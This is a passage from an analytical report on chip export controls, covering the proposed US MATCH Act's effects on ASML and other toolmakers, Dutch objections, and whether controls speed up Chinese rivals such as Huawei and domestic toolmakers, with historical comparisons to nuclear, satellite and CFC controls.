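Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy early, because the Dutch government announced its DUV rules about six months before they took effect and it was clear that more might follow. China's two main memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In 2023 ASML also filled older Chinese orders with machines freed up when chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries during a slump.

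The threat of a limit can raise a producer's sales for a while, at the expense of later years, because customers stockpile. In October 2025 ASML warned that it expected its Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026 (Reuters, 2025). Earlier stockpiling probably explains a good part of that forecast. The MATCH Act can't explain it, because nobody had introduced the bill yet.

### What the MATCH Act would require

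The bill gives the American government a deadline to reach agreement with its allies. If an ally has not matched the American limits by then, the Commerce Department must itself apply them to that country's toolmakers. It could use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. ASML's machines rely on it partly because Cymer, a subsidiary in California, makes light sources for them. Congress used similar leverage in 1978 against foreign nuclear companies that needed American fuel or licences.

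The bill sets two limits. The first applies across China and covers tools that the country cannot yet make in quantity to a comparable standard, including immersion DUV machines. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories, so South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix could keep equipping their memory plants in China. The second applies to listed factories and covers nearly every foreign tool, along with repairs, spare parts and software updates.

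The House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from a softer version of the bill Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced. The table compares the original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with the replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Bill as introduced, 2 April | Substitute for the committee's vote, 22 April |
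|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Sales to listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Listed factories | Advanced chip factories; any site that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned; their affiliates and partners | Advanced chip factories; sites of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that American rules already restrict; Chinese toolmakers |
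| Immersion DUV machines | Countrywide limit | Countrywide limit |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Countrywide limit | No longer named |

A Chinese chipmaker can buy a machine for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains, so the original bill covered whole companies. The substitute leaves more room for such moves, although the countrywide limit would still prevent them for new immersion machines.

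The substitute is unclear on servicing, which matters a great deal to ASML. Freifeld reported that applications for servicing licences would no longer face a policy of denial. But the text requires officials to certify that they review these applications "under the same standard", a phrase that comes immediately after a clause about a presumption of denial. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in May that the proposal included a presumption of denial for servicing too (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*).

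The committee approved the substitute, with amendments, by 36 to 8, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. On 12 November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott reportedly agreed to include it along with two other measures.

The deadline in the final version depends on whose text the negotiators use. Press reports in November still gave 150 days, the figure in the Senate bill. If the president signed the law on 31 December, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August. Chinese companies could use those months to stockpile more machines. Under both House texts, officials who want an extension must show Congress what they have done to prevent this stockpiling.

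ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the resulting controls as almost immutable. That seems too strong, because both House versions of the bill expire after five years.

### What would ASML lose?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. The same site reports that people usually estimate ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Others warn that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. These figures mostly measure different things.

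We can check the Chinese service revenue against ASML's accounts. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, of which 29.1%, or about €9.5 billion, came from China. In the third quarter the company earned €2.0 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrades (ASML 2025), or about €8 billion at an annual rate. That leaves about €24.7 billion from machines, of which China's 33% was about €8.2 billion. The remaining €1.3 billion or so of Chinese revenue should be from servicing and upgrades. This is about $1.6 billion at the exchange rate in the Reuters report, a little above the usual range.

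Dassen's estimate of 14–15% equals €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion of 2025 revenue, more than three times what ASML seems to earn from servicing in China. He was probably also counting lost sales of new machines, either because the bill would bar them or because customers won't buy a machine that nobody may repair. IO+ describes the figure as the cost of a servicing ban, which is therefore misleading if that means lost servicing revenue alone.

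The estimate of up to $9 billion appears to count all of ASML's sales in China, including some that the bill would still allow. ASML's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was €9.3 billion (ASML 2026), or about €37 billion at an annual rate. China's expected 20% share would be €7.4 billion, or $8.6 billion. Under the bill, foreign-owned factories could keep buying, and so could older Chinese factories that use dry DUV machines. If Dassen's percentages apply to 2026, ASML would lose roughly three-quarters of its Chinese revenue.

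His figures also imply that the lost business is more profitable than average, since operating income would fall by more than revenue. ASML could replace some of that business. In October 2025 it did not expect total sales in 2026 to fall below the 2025 level, despite the drop in sales to China (ASML 2025). Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 14% above the quarterly average for 2025. EUV machines, which ASML could not sell to China, made up two-thirds of new orders by value in the third quarter of 2025.

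A ban would still cost ASML money, even if its sales grow elsewhere. ASML can't redirect its output to other customers as easily as Nvidia can. It would have to switch its factories from DUV to EUV machines, or find other chipmakers that want more DUV machines. It can't shift the service revenue to other customers at all, because the machines it services are in Chinese factories.

A servicing ban would also expose ASML to penalties in China. This year the Chinese government adopted decrees under which foreign companies face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that China had also announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help to carry out such measures (Sjoerdsma 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. This risk is a compliance cost in the profit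 test, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of it.

### 300 machines or 1,400?

Press counts of ASML's machines in China range from about 300 to about 1,400. The lower figure probably covers only immersion DUV machines. IO+ used it for DUV machines in October and for ASML systems in general in November, but it's too low for either. ASML sold 72 new and refurbished lithography machines worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, and China accounted for 42% of their value. If China also took 42% of the machines, it bought about 30 that quarter. At that pace it would have bought 300 in two and a half years, and ASML has been selling there for decades.

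The higher figure appears to come from the head of ASML's Chinese business, who was counting all the lithography and measuring machines installed in China by the end of 2023. The total must be higher now. The count of immersion machines is a better starting point for estimating how many advanced chips China could make. The higher figure is a better guide to ASML's service business, though it includes many older machines that the bill would not affect.

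### Do American toolmakers want stricter rules for others?

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three big American toolmakers, each got roughly a third of their revenue from China in the 2025 financial year, according to their annual reports. Tokyo Electron, their main Japanese competitor, got about two-fifths.

American rules bar the American companies from servicing tools in China's most advanced chip factories. The Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do this, even for models they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk.

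| Company | Main tools | May it service advanced Chinese factories? | Probable effect if allies match American limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography | Yes | Loses sales and servicing, with few rivals to be protected from |
| Tokyo Electron | Etching, deposition, wafer coating | Yes | Loses its advantage over Applied Materials and Lam |
| Applied Materials | Deposition, etching | No | Wins back no sales, but a close rival loses its advantage |
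| Lam Research | Etching, deposition | No | Much the same as Applied Materials |
| KLA | Inspection and measurement | No | Smaller gain, since it has fewer close foreign rivals |

Servicing also affects future sales. A Chinese company that runs both old and advanced factories may prefer to buy from Tokyo Electron because it can service its tools in both. ChinaTalk says allied companies earn as much as 25% of their income from servicing tools in China. That figure is too high for ASML, which earns about 4% of its revenue from servicing there, but being able to service tools is an advantage even if the share is lower.

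American toolmakers have complained that the controls still do not treat all suppliers alike, Freifeld reports. The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar complaint to the Commerce Department in January 2024 comments and asked for multilateral controls. DuPont had wanted CFC controls to bind its European competitors for much the same reason.

But a company that complains about unequal rules could want the government either to tighten the rules for foreign companies or to loosen them for American ones. Applied Materials and Lam would gain more from looser American rules, which would bring back sales, than from matching rules, which would only take sales away from Tokyo Electron.

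The industry's reaction to the bill suggests that the American companies will accept stricter limits on foreign rivals but not on themselves. Freifeld writes that the first version alarmed toolmakers in the United States and abroad because it added countrywide restrictions as well as aligning the existing ones. The revised bill dropped the countrywide limit on Lam's and Tokyo Electron's cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out that the concession is narrow, because American rules already restrict shipments of these tools to advanced factories.

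The revised bill kept its limit on immersion DUV machines, which no American company makes. Who asked for which change is not public, so this doesn't prove that American firms got the bill rewritten at ASML's expense. The change also helped Tokyo Electron, and the sponsors had a security reason to keep the DUV limit, because American officials consider DUV the bigger gap.

Two clauses in the House substitute openly protect American companies. One bars officials from using an extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over companies from allied countries. The other provides that nothing in the bill directs officials to impose limits alone while an ally's controls have a weaker practical effect. So Congress was writing a common rule and trying to ensure that American toolmakers would not be the only ones to follow any new limit.

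ASML gains little from a common rule because it has no rival in EUV and only one, Nikon, in immersion DUV, and Japan already controls Nikon's exports. Nikon could take relatively little business from ASML, whereas Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and Lam could take a lot from one another. So ASML would bear most of the cost of the DUV limit and get hardly any of the benefit.

All the toolmakers might gain from another part of the bill. It treats the factories of Chinese toolmakers as listed sites, so companies such as NAURA and AMEC, which compete with Applied Materials and Lam, could no longer buy foreign components for their machines. This is close to Salop and Scheffman's case of a rule that raises rivals' costs. It is unclear whether the rule would hold the Chinese companies back for long, and ASML says that limits will speed up their progress.

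### Who gains from restricting Chinese memory makers?

A ban on selling tools has more potential "bootleggers" than a ban on selling chips, because the barred buyers are chipmakers that compete with American and allied firms. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory in computers, and YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data. If they can't expand, their rivals can sell more or charge more.

Micron, the largest American memory maker, competes with both. So do Samsung and SK Hynix, and the bill exempts their existing factories in China. For all three companies, the MATCH Act has the main attraction of a product control, which is that it limits total supply while they keep producing. This gives Micron a commercial interest in the bill but doesn't prove that it lobbied for it. Samsung and SK Hynix also have to consider what the Chinese government might do to their factories.

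Memory buyers would pay for any gain. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disrupting CXMT and YMTC would raise prices for devices and servers when the United States wants more reliable supplies. It mentions both large cloud companies and consumer electronics makers. Some of the cloud companies supported the GAIN AI Act, but they have less reason to support a bill that makes their memory more expensive.

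CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled machines, so a ban on new sales might not affect memory prices for several years. A ban on servicing could affect prices much sooner. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, the share of Chinese factories' chips that are usable would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months.

### The Dutch objections and the sponsors' replies

On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed", Zhang reports. Sjoerdsma had raised the bill in June with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and with members of Congress. Dutch ministers had also raised it while accompanying the king and queen on a visit to the United States.

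Their main objection is that American law would govern exports from the Netherlands. A foreign ministry spokesperson called this "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc. Sjoerdsma told parliament that each country is responsible for its own export law. He also objected that the MATCH Act names countries and presumes refusal, whereas under European law officials treat all destinations alike and decide each application on its merits. He added that broad measures could significantly reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position.

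The sponsors reply that the allies have had years to act. Congresswoman Maggie Goodlander's office argues in *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* that US allies have not fully matched American controls and that China exploits the gaps. According to IO+, FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, regards DUV lithography as the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. The pending Senate version is more conciliatory and describes a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the best path.

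John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also appeals to ASML's own interest. He told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use ASML's machines to develop its own toolmakers, which would eventually take the market from ASML and its competitors. ASML also expects Chinese competition but thinks the controls will hasten it.

ChinaTalk compares the dispute to one in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to provoke such a reaction, because the United States has negotiated for years and a ban would hurt particular companies more than it would endanger an allied country. Allies can still defy an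 American order, as they did in 1982, but ASML would find this difficult as long as it needs American parts.

### ASML's interest and the state's

ASML and the Dutch government both oppose the bill, but the government does not appear to be speaking for the company. It blocked the EUV sale in 2019 and has limited DUV sales since 2023, both at ASML's expense. According to the Tweede Kamer, when a member of parliament asked in 2024 about American legislators' request to ASML for information, the minister replied that ASML decides on its own answer and that export controls exist to strengthen security.

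ASML objects to losing business, and it would lose the same business if the Dutch parliament passed the American limits itself. The Dutch government's complaint is about sovereignty, so compensating ASML for every lost sale would not resolve it.

Sovereignty is only part of the government's reasoning, which also openly includes the damage to Dutch companies. The bill would let the United States lift its own controls on any ally that had adopted equivalent ones, so the Netherlands could keep control of its export law by agreeing to the American limits. The government has not offered to do this and prefers to decide case by case. But it also told parliament that national security is the deciding factor in export control. If Dutch officials came to share the American view of what China does with immersion machines, ASML could lose these sales even if Congress didn't pass the bill, as it lost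 its first EUV order from China in 2019.

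## Do controls create new rival suppliers, as the firms warn?

ASML and Nvidia both warn that limits on their sales will speed up their Chinese competitors' progress. Nvidia's Jensen Huang complains that American policy forced the company to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. The full warning is that a barred buyer builds its own industry, which then also sells to other countries, until the supplier club no longer controls the product.

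The growth of a Chinese supplier would not by itself prove the warning right. China might have built the industry just as fast without the bans. Even if the bans sped it up, resuming sales might not slow it. And a supplier that serves only its home market takes no customers from the club in other countries.

### What is a delay worth?

In an invented example, an exporter earns 20 a year from a foreign buyer. If its government bans the sales, the buyer's own industry will be ready in five years, and from then on it will cost the exporter 50 a year in other countries. If the sales continue, they last until the rival is ready, which happens d years later than it would under the ban. With a discount rate of 10% and profits counted at the end of each year, the ban costs the exporter:

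cost = 20 × (1 − 1.1^−(5+d)) / 0.1 + 500 / 1.1^5 − 500 / 1.1^(5+d)

The first term is the lost profit on sales to the buyer. The other two terms give the later losses that selling would have postponed, since a permanent loss of 50 a year has a present value of 500 at this discount rate.

| Effect of selling on the rival | Lost profit on the buyer | Later losses that selling would postpone | Total cost of the ban |
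|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives 2 years sooner | 50 | −65 | −15 |
| No effect | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| Arrives 2 years later | 97 | 54 | 151 |
| Arrives 5 years later | 123 | 118 | 241 |

If selling does not delay the rival, the exporter suffers the later loss with or without a ban, so the ban costs it only the lost sales. If selling delays the rival by five years, the ban costs three times as much. If selling makes the rival arrive two years sooner, perhaps because the buyer copies the product, the ban leaves the exporter slightly better off.

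For a government that wants to keep the product from the buyer, the ban works better than continued sales because the buyer goes without for five years. If sales continue and delay the rival by two years, the buyer has the exporter's product for all seven years and its own after that. The delay is useful only if the government also wants to keep the buyer dependent or keep its own firm dominant in other countries.

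### Brazil after the German deal

Brazil turned to its own nuclear programme after foreign suppliers disappointed it. The Wilson Center traces Brazil's wish to master the fuel cycle to 1953–54, when a Brazilian admiral bought enrichment centrifuges from the University of Göttingen and the United States had them seized. Under a 1975 agreement with West Germany, Brazil received the jet-nozzle enrichment process, but inspections were stricter than it had expected and costs rose with little to show for them. In 1978 it began a second programme outside international safeguards, planning to develop its own enrichment process, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives.

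The Wilson Center attributes this programme partly to American pressure on the German deal. That seems fair, but Brazil's ambition was already 25 years old, and the nozzle would probably have disappointed it anyway. Denial may have had more effect on the kind of programme Brazil chose. At a briefing in February 1978, President Ernesto Geisel and his foreign minister accepted that Brazil might join the Non-Proliferation Treaty if that was the only way to get the centrifuge. Suppliers may have missed a chance to trade the technology for inspections of everything Brazil had, although the two men were not making an offer.

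In 1987 Brazil announced that it had enriched uranium on its own, but it never became a significant supplier to other countries. KWU therefore lost no foreign market to a Brazilian rival, although Brazil learned to make the technology that suppliers had withheld.

### American satellites after 1999

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its munitions list. Congress had ordered the change after an inquiry into whether two American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets. Sales even to allied customers now needed a State Department licence. European manufacturers responded by offering satellites that had none of the controlled American parts and could therefore be launched on cheap Chinese rockets.

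American companies' share of the world satellite market fell after the 1999 rule, and the industry blamed the rule. The companies probably did lose some orders because of it. But the telecoms boom collapsed soon afterwards, and the world orders so few large satellites that a few contracts can change market shares a great deal. The European manufacturers were also well established before 1999, so the rule helped existing rivals rather than creating new ones.

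China, the country Congress had in mind, did start exporting satellites. It launched a communications satellite for Nigeria in 2007, but the satellite failed the next year. Congress let the government relax the satellite export rules in 2013 but kept the bar on exports to China.

The satellite case illustrates the risk of one country imposing controls alone better than it illustrates the risk of barring buyers. A customer in France or Brazil could switch to a European satellite at once, whereas a customer that wants an alternative to Nvidia's best chips can turn to AMD, which faces the same American limits.

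### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

China's government had wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022. In 2014 it published national guidelines for the industry and set up an investment fund, which raised nearly 139 billion yuan in its first round. The following year, its Made in China 2025 industrial plan set a target of making 70% of core components and materials domestically by 2025. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC were founded in 2016. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018, a year before the United States sanctioned the company.

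So China would have had AI chips and chipmaking tools of some kind without the controls. But its suppliers lacked customers, because a Chinese factory that could buy the best foreign machine had little reason to test a worse local one. DuPont's substitutes also lacked customers while CFCs were cheap.

The controls gave local suppliers those customers. MERICS, a German research institute, writes that Huawei has become the central force in the state's chip effort since the 2019 sanctions. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access to frontier technology in the short term but are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for autonomy. Both judgements are plausible, but a more urgent push may not produce more chips.

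The Chinese government also protects local suppliers. It requires companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. Regulators have told new data-centre projects that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Huawei would therefore face no foreign competition in part of its home market even if the United States lifted every control.

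### How much can Huawei make?

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by The Standard. That gave Huawei 28% of the market by number of chips. Nvidia had 34%, with 678,000. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted or whether they included smuggled chips.

Chip counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, because Huawei's chips are much weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a detailed study by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei reportedly expects the same figure for 2026, though it would ship only about 1.1 million if it continued at IDC's rate for the first half of the year. Its best chip, the Ascend 950,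 has roughly half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, with an upper limit of 6%.

The main limit on China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate the supply, and the United States restricted exports of it to China in December 2024. Epoch estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before then. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted 11.4 million from Samsung alone, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*.

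Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and half use slower memory. As of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

Prices also reflect this shortage. In September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT card, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000. At the quoted price, the card costs nearly as much as Nvidia's B300, which on paper does almost seven times as many calculations per second.

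Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is a further limit. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer, then:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch, a 137 mm² phone chip yields 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² chip would yield only 12%. By the same formula, the two 665 mm² pieces of silicon in Huawei's 2025 chip would each yield about 18%, and the 400 mm² pieces in the Ascend 950 about 35%. Huawei probably made the Ascend 950's pieces smaller to raise the yield. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, gets a 26% yield on such advanced chips, compared with 90% at TSMC.

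In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that SMIC's newest process would have low yields and would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. Epoch reports that Huawei uses this process for the Ascend 950, so TechInsights was too pessimistic about viability, but it may well be right about yields.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ more widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave what it called a conservative estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. In February 2026 Nikkei's sources put China's total output at under 20,000 a month, with a goal of 100,000 within one or two years, according to TrendForce (2026). The disagreement matters less while memory supply limits AI chip production more than wafer capacity does.

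### Would selling Nvidia's chips slow Huawei down?

The chip controls probably won't create a new rival supplier this year. Huawei can't make enough chips to satisfy its home market, so if Nvidia sold another 100,000 in China, Chinese companies would buy those and Huawei's too. The strongest reply to Huang is that a ban on selling chips gives Huawei more customers, but the limits on memory and lithography machines stop it from making enough chips to supply them.

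Nvidia's best argument is about software, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch thinks this could improve Huawei's software considerably, although that software is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not complete the run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Without access to Nvidia chips, DeepSeek would have had to keep working on the problem.

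This argument may become stronger as memory becomes less scarce, because extra customers will then do more to raise Huawei's output. Epoch expects Nvidia's supply of usable memory to be 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, but only 11 times in 2028. Even so, the gap in output would remain large. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts come from a model with many uncertain inputs, but the gap is wide enough that sizeable errors would not close it.

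Selling American AI chips to China can delay Huawei's rise as a rival only if the Chinese government allows companies to buy them, and the American licences of early 2026 had led to no shipments by mid-May. Even if the earlier bans convinced the Chinese government not to rely on American suppliers, lifting them now would not change its mind.

Restricted chips have also reached China despite the ban. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips now there draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Its authors work for SemiAnalysis and rely partly on private data, but they also cite public trade figures, in which China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The figures differ because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination. They include ordinary servers, so AI chips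 don't account for the whole gap.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the AI computing power available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Huawei has therefore grown under a partial ban, and a tighter ban might help it more.

There is little sign of Huawei taking Nvidia's customers in other countries. Inc. Russia mentions interest in Malaysia and Egypt, though it is unclear whether the interest is Huawei's or DeepSeek's. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make this year. Orders like that at home leave Huawei with few chips to export.

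### Chinese toolmakers

The warning has more support for chipmaking tools. Chinese-made machines were about 35% of those installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Their share of new purchases by value was only about 23%, according to the Chinese research firm Jiwei (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). The gap suggests that Chinese tools are mostly the cheaper ones.

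The gains vary by type of tool. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, Tavenner (2026) finds that Chinese companies gained most in deposition, etching, cleaning and ion implantation, which embeds charged atoms in the silicon. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas. They lost some of their share in tools for assembling, testing and packaging finished chips.

That last result supports the toolmakers' argument, because export controls cover much less of the packaging equipment. Epoch says most of the machines for bonding chips together are uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, saw China's share of its sales rise from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Chinese toolmakers gained where the controls were tight and lost ground where foreign companies could sell freely. Other differences between the tools could also explain this,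 and lithography does not fit the pattern.

The experience of two South Korean toolmakers counts against the firms' warning. HK01's *韓國半導體設備商在華營收跌逾40% 中企設備自給率升破五成* reports that Jusung and PSK each lost more than 40% of their Chinese revenue in 2025. An analyst attributed Jusung's fall mainly to a pause in CXMT's spending. PSK was willing to sell to China but was still losing its main business, machines that strip light-sensitive coating off wafers, to Chinese competitors.

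Chinese toolmakers are not yet earning much from their success. Hsiao (2026) found in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* that nine of ten listed companies increased revenue by between 14% and 49% in the first half of 2026, but gross margins mostly did not rise. The companies seem to be winning share partly by charging less. Lower prices could eventually make them tough competitors abroad, although their gains so far have come in their home market.

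### Lithography

A state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, has begun producing immersion DUV machines, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. It plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML shipped 131 in 2025. The Chinese machines need more testing. Herald Business' *China begins producing DUV lithography machines, sending semiconductor equipment stocks tumbling* adds that some critical parts reportedly come from Japan and that suppliers are running late. China also has a prototype EUV machine, but it is years from production. Announcements are weak evidence that a machine will be used, since a Chinese immersion machine announced in 2023 has never gone into use, according to Heffernan.

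ASML's shares fell 8.4% on the news, but its pricing suggests that Chinese customers lacked a good alternative. Herald Business reports that they had recently accepted price increases of about 10% on some of ASML's simpler DUV machines.

ASML's strongest argument is that Chinese factories will use a bad local machine only if they cannot buy a good foreign one, and that toolmakers improve their machines by having them used in working factories. The analysts in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) think ASML's dominance is safe unless the United States steps in. IO+ reports that critics of the MATCH Act also warn that Chinese engineers may take ASML's machines apart and copy them if ASML stops maintaining them.

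The bill's supporters can reply that selling tools also creates rivals, because it helps new chipmakers compete with existing ones. CXMT had 9.5% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures Heffernan cites. HK01 reports that Chinese tools make up 40% to 50% of CXMT's existing production lines, so at least half of the tools on those lines are foreign. ASML and other foreign toolmakers therefore helped to equip a competitor to Micron and Samsung. CXMT is also the company most likely to relieve Huawei's memory shortage.

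The controls have probably sped up the rise of Chinese competitors in etching, deposition and cleaning tools that would have appeared anyway. Chinese production of lithography tools is still too small to show whether the same will happen there. A ban on servicing would be the hardest test of ASML's argument, because Chinese factories would then need Aishengna's machines, however poor, to replace those that broke down.

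## What makes producers support or obey a control?

ASML and Nvidia object to controls mainly because they expect to lose money, and governments can change how much they lose. Governments have restricted a firm's rivals along with the firm, created demand for products it is still allowed to sell, taken part of its gain, punished violations, and offered compensation or time to adjust. Some of these methods make a control easier to keep, but others give the government a reason to relax it.

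### Binding the rivals

The Montreal Protocol limited the sales that a member's firms could lose to producers outside the treaty. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and a later amendment banned exports to them from 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and a possible ban on products made with CFCs, such as circuit boards. A country that stayed out could keep its CFC factories but might lose export markets for much more valuable goods. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first countries to ratify did not have to make cuts on their own.

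Dugoua argues that the trade limits made the treaty economically binding and put competing CFC firms on equal terms. She cites earlier research suggesting that the limits solved the enforcement problem and helped bring in nearly every country. Developing countries were also offered money to help them comply, so it is hard to say how much the trade limits achieved alone. In 1993 the members decided not to impose one of the threatened limits, a ban on products made with CFCs, because customs officers could not reliably tell whether a factory had used CFCs to clean a circuit board.

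A similar trade ban would be harder to use for chips. The CFC makers' governments could threaten to close a large market to outsiders, but a government that restricts chip sales to China gives up a market. The United States has relied instead on the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, foreign competitors that need American technology risk losing it if they take orders that American firms must refuse.

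In 2020 the United States used this rule against Huawei. TSMC, which had earned about a seventh of its revenue from Huawei the year before, stopped supplying it that September. TSMC's revenue still rose by about a quarter in 2020, because other customers wanted the capacity. The rule also stopped foreign chip designers from replacing the American suppliers that Huawei had lost.

It worked less well for hard disk drives, which only three companies make in quantity. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its drives. Seagate became Huawei's only supplier and sold the company about $1.1 billion worth of drives in roughly a year. It was like the reactor vendor that offers sensitive technology while its competitor withholds it. A firm can therefore gain by interpreting a common rule more loosely than its competitors do, at least until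 the government acts.

The rule can also encourage other governments to adopt controls. When the United States extended the rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which already had controls. The MATCH Act would make such exemptions depend more strictly on matching American limits. Over time, though, the rule may encourage foreign firms to redesign their products to avoid American parts, as European satellite makers did after 1999.

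### Creating a market for what remains legal

The CFC phaseout created a market for more expensive substitutes by forcing customers who still needed a refrigerant to switch. Regulators also affected which substitutes firms could sell. Dugoua notes that in 1988 the US Food and Drug Administration approved HCFC-22 for fast-food foams and grocery display packaging. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 then required the EPA to publish lists of acceptable and unacceptable substitutes. Approval could make years of research profitable, but DuPont found with HCFCs that a later restriction could ruin the investment.

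Governments could make customers give up CFCs, but those customers didn't have to buy replacements from DuPont. Electronics companies, for example, switched to other cleaning methods. A government that promises a producer a replacement market may be tempted to protect that market from cheaper alternatives, and the public would then pay for the producer's support.

Allied governments could buy or subsidise the chips that China can no longer buy. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) describes European plans for €30 billion of "AI gigafactories", most of which have no funding yet. Even if Europe spent the whole amount on Nvidia's products, it would equal less than a third of the company's revenue in the quarter to October. Nvidia already has more customers than it can supply, so a promise of further orders would hardly change its view of the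 controls, though such a promise would become more valuable if the AI boom ended.

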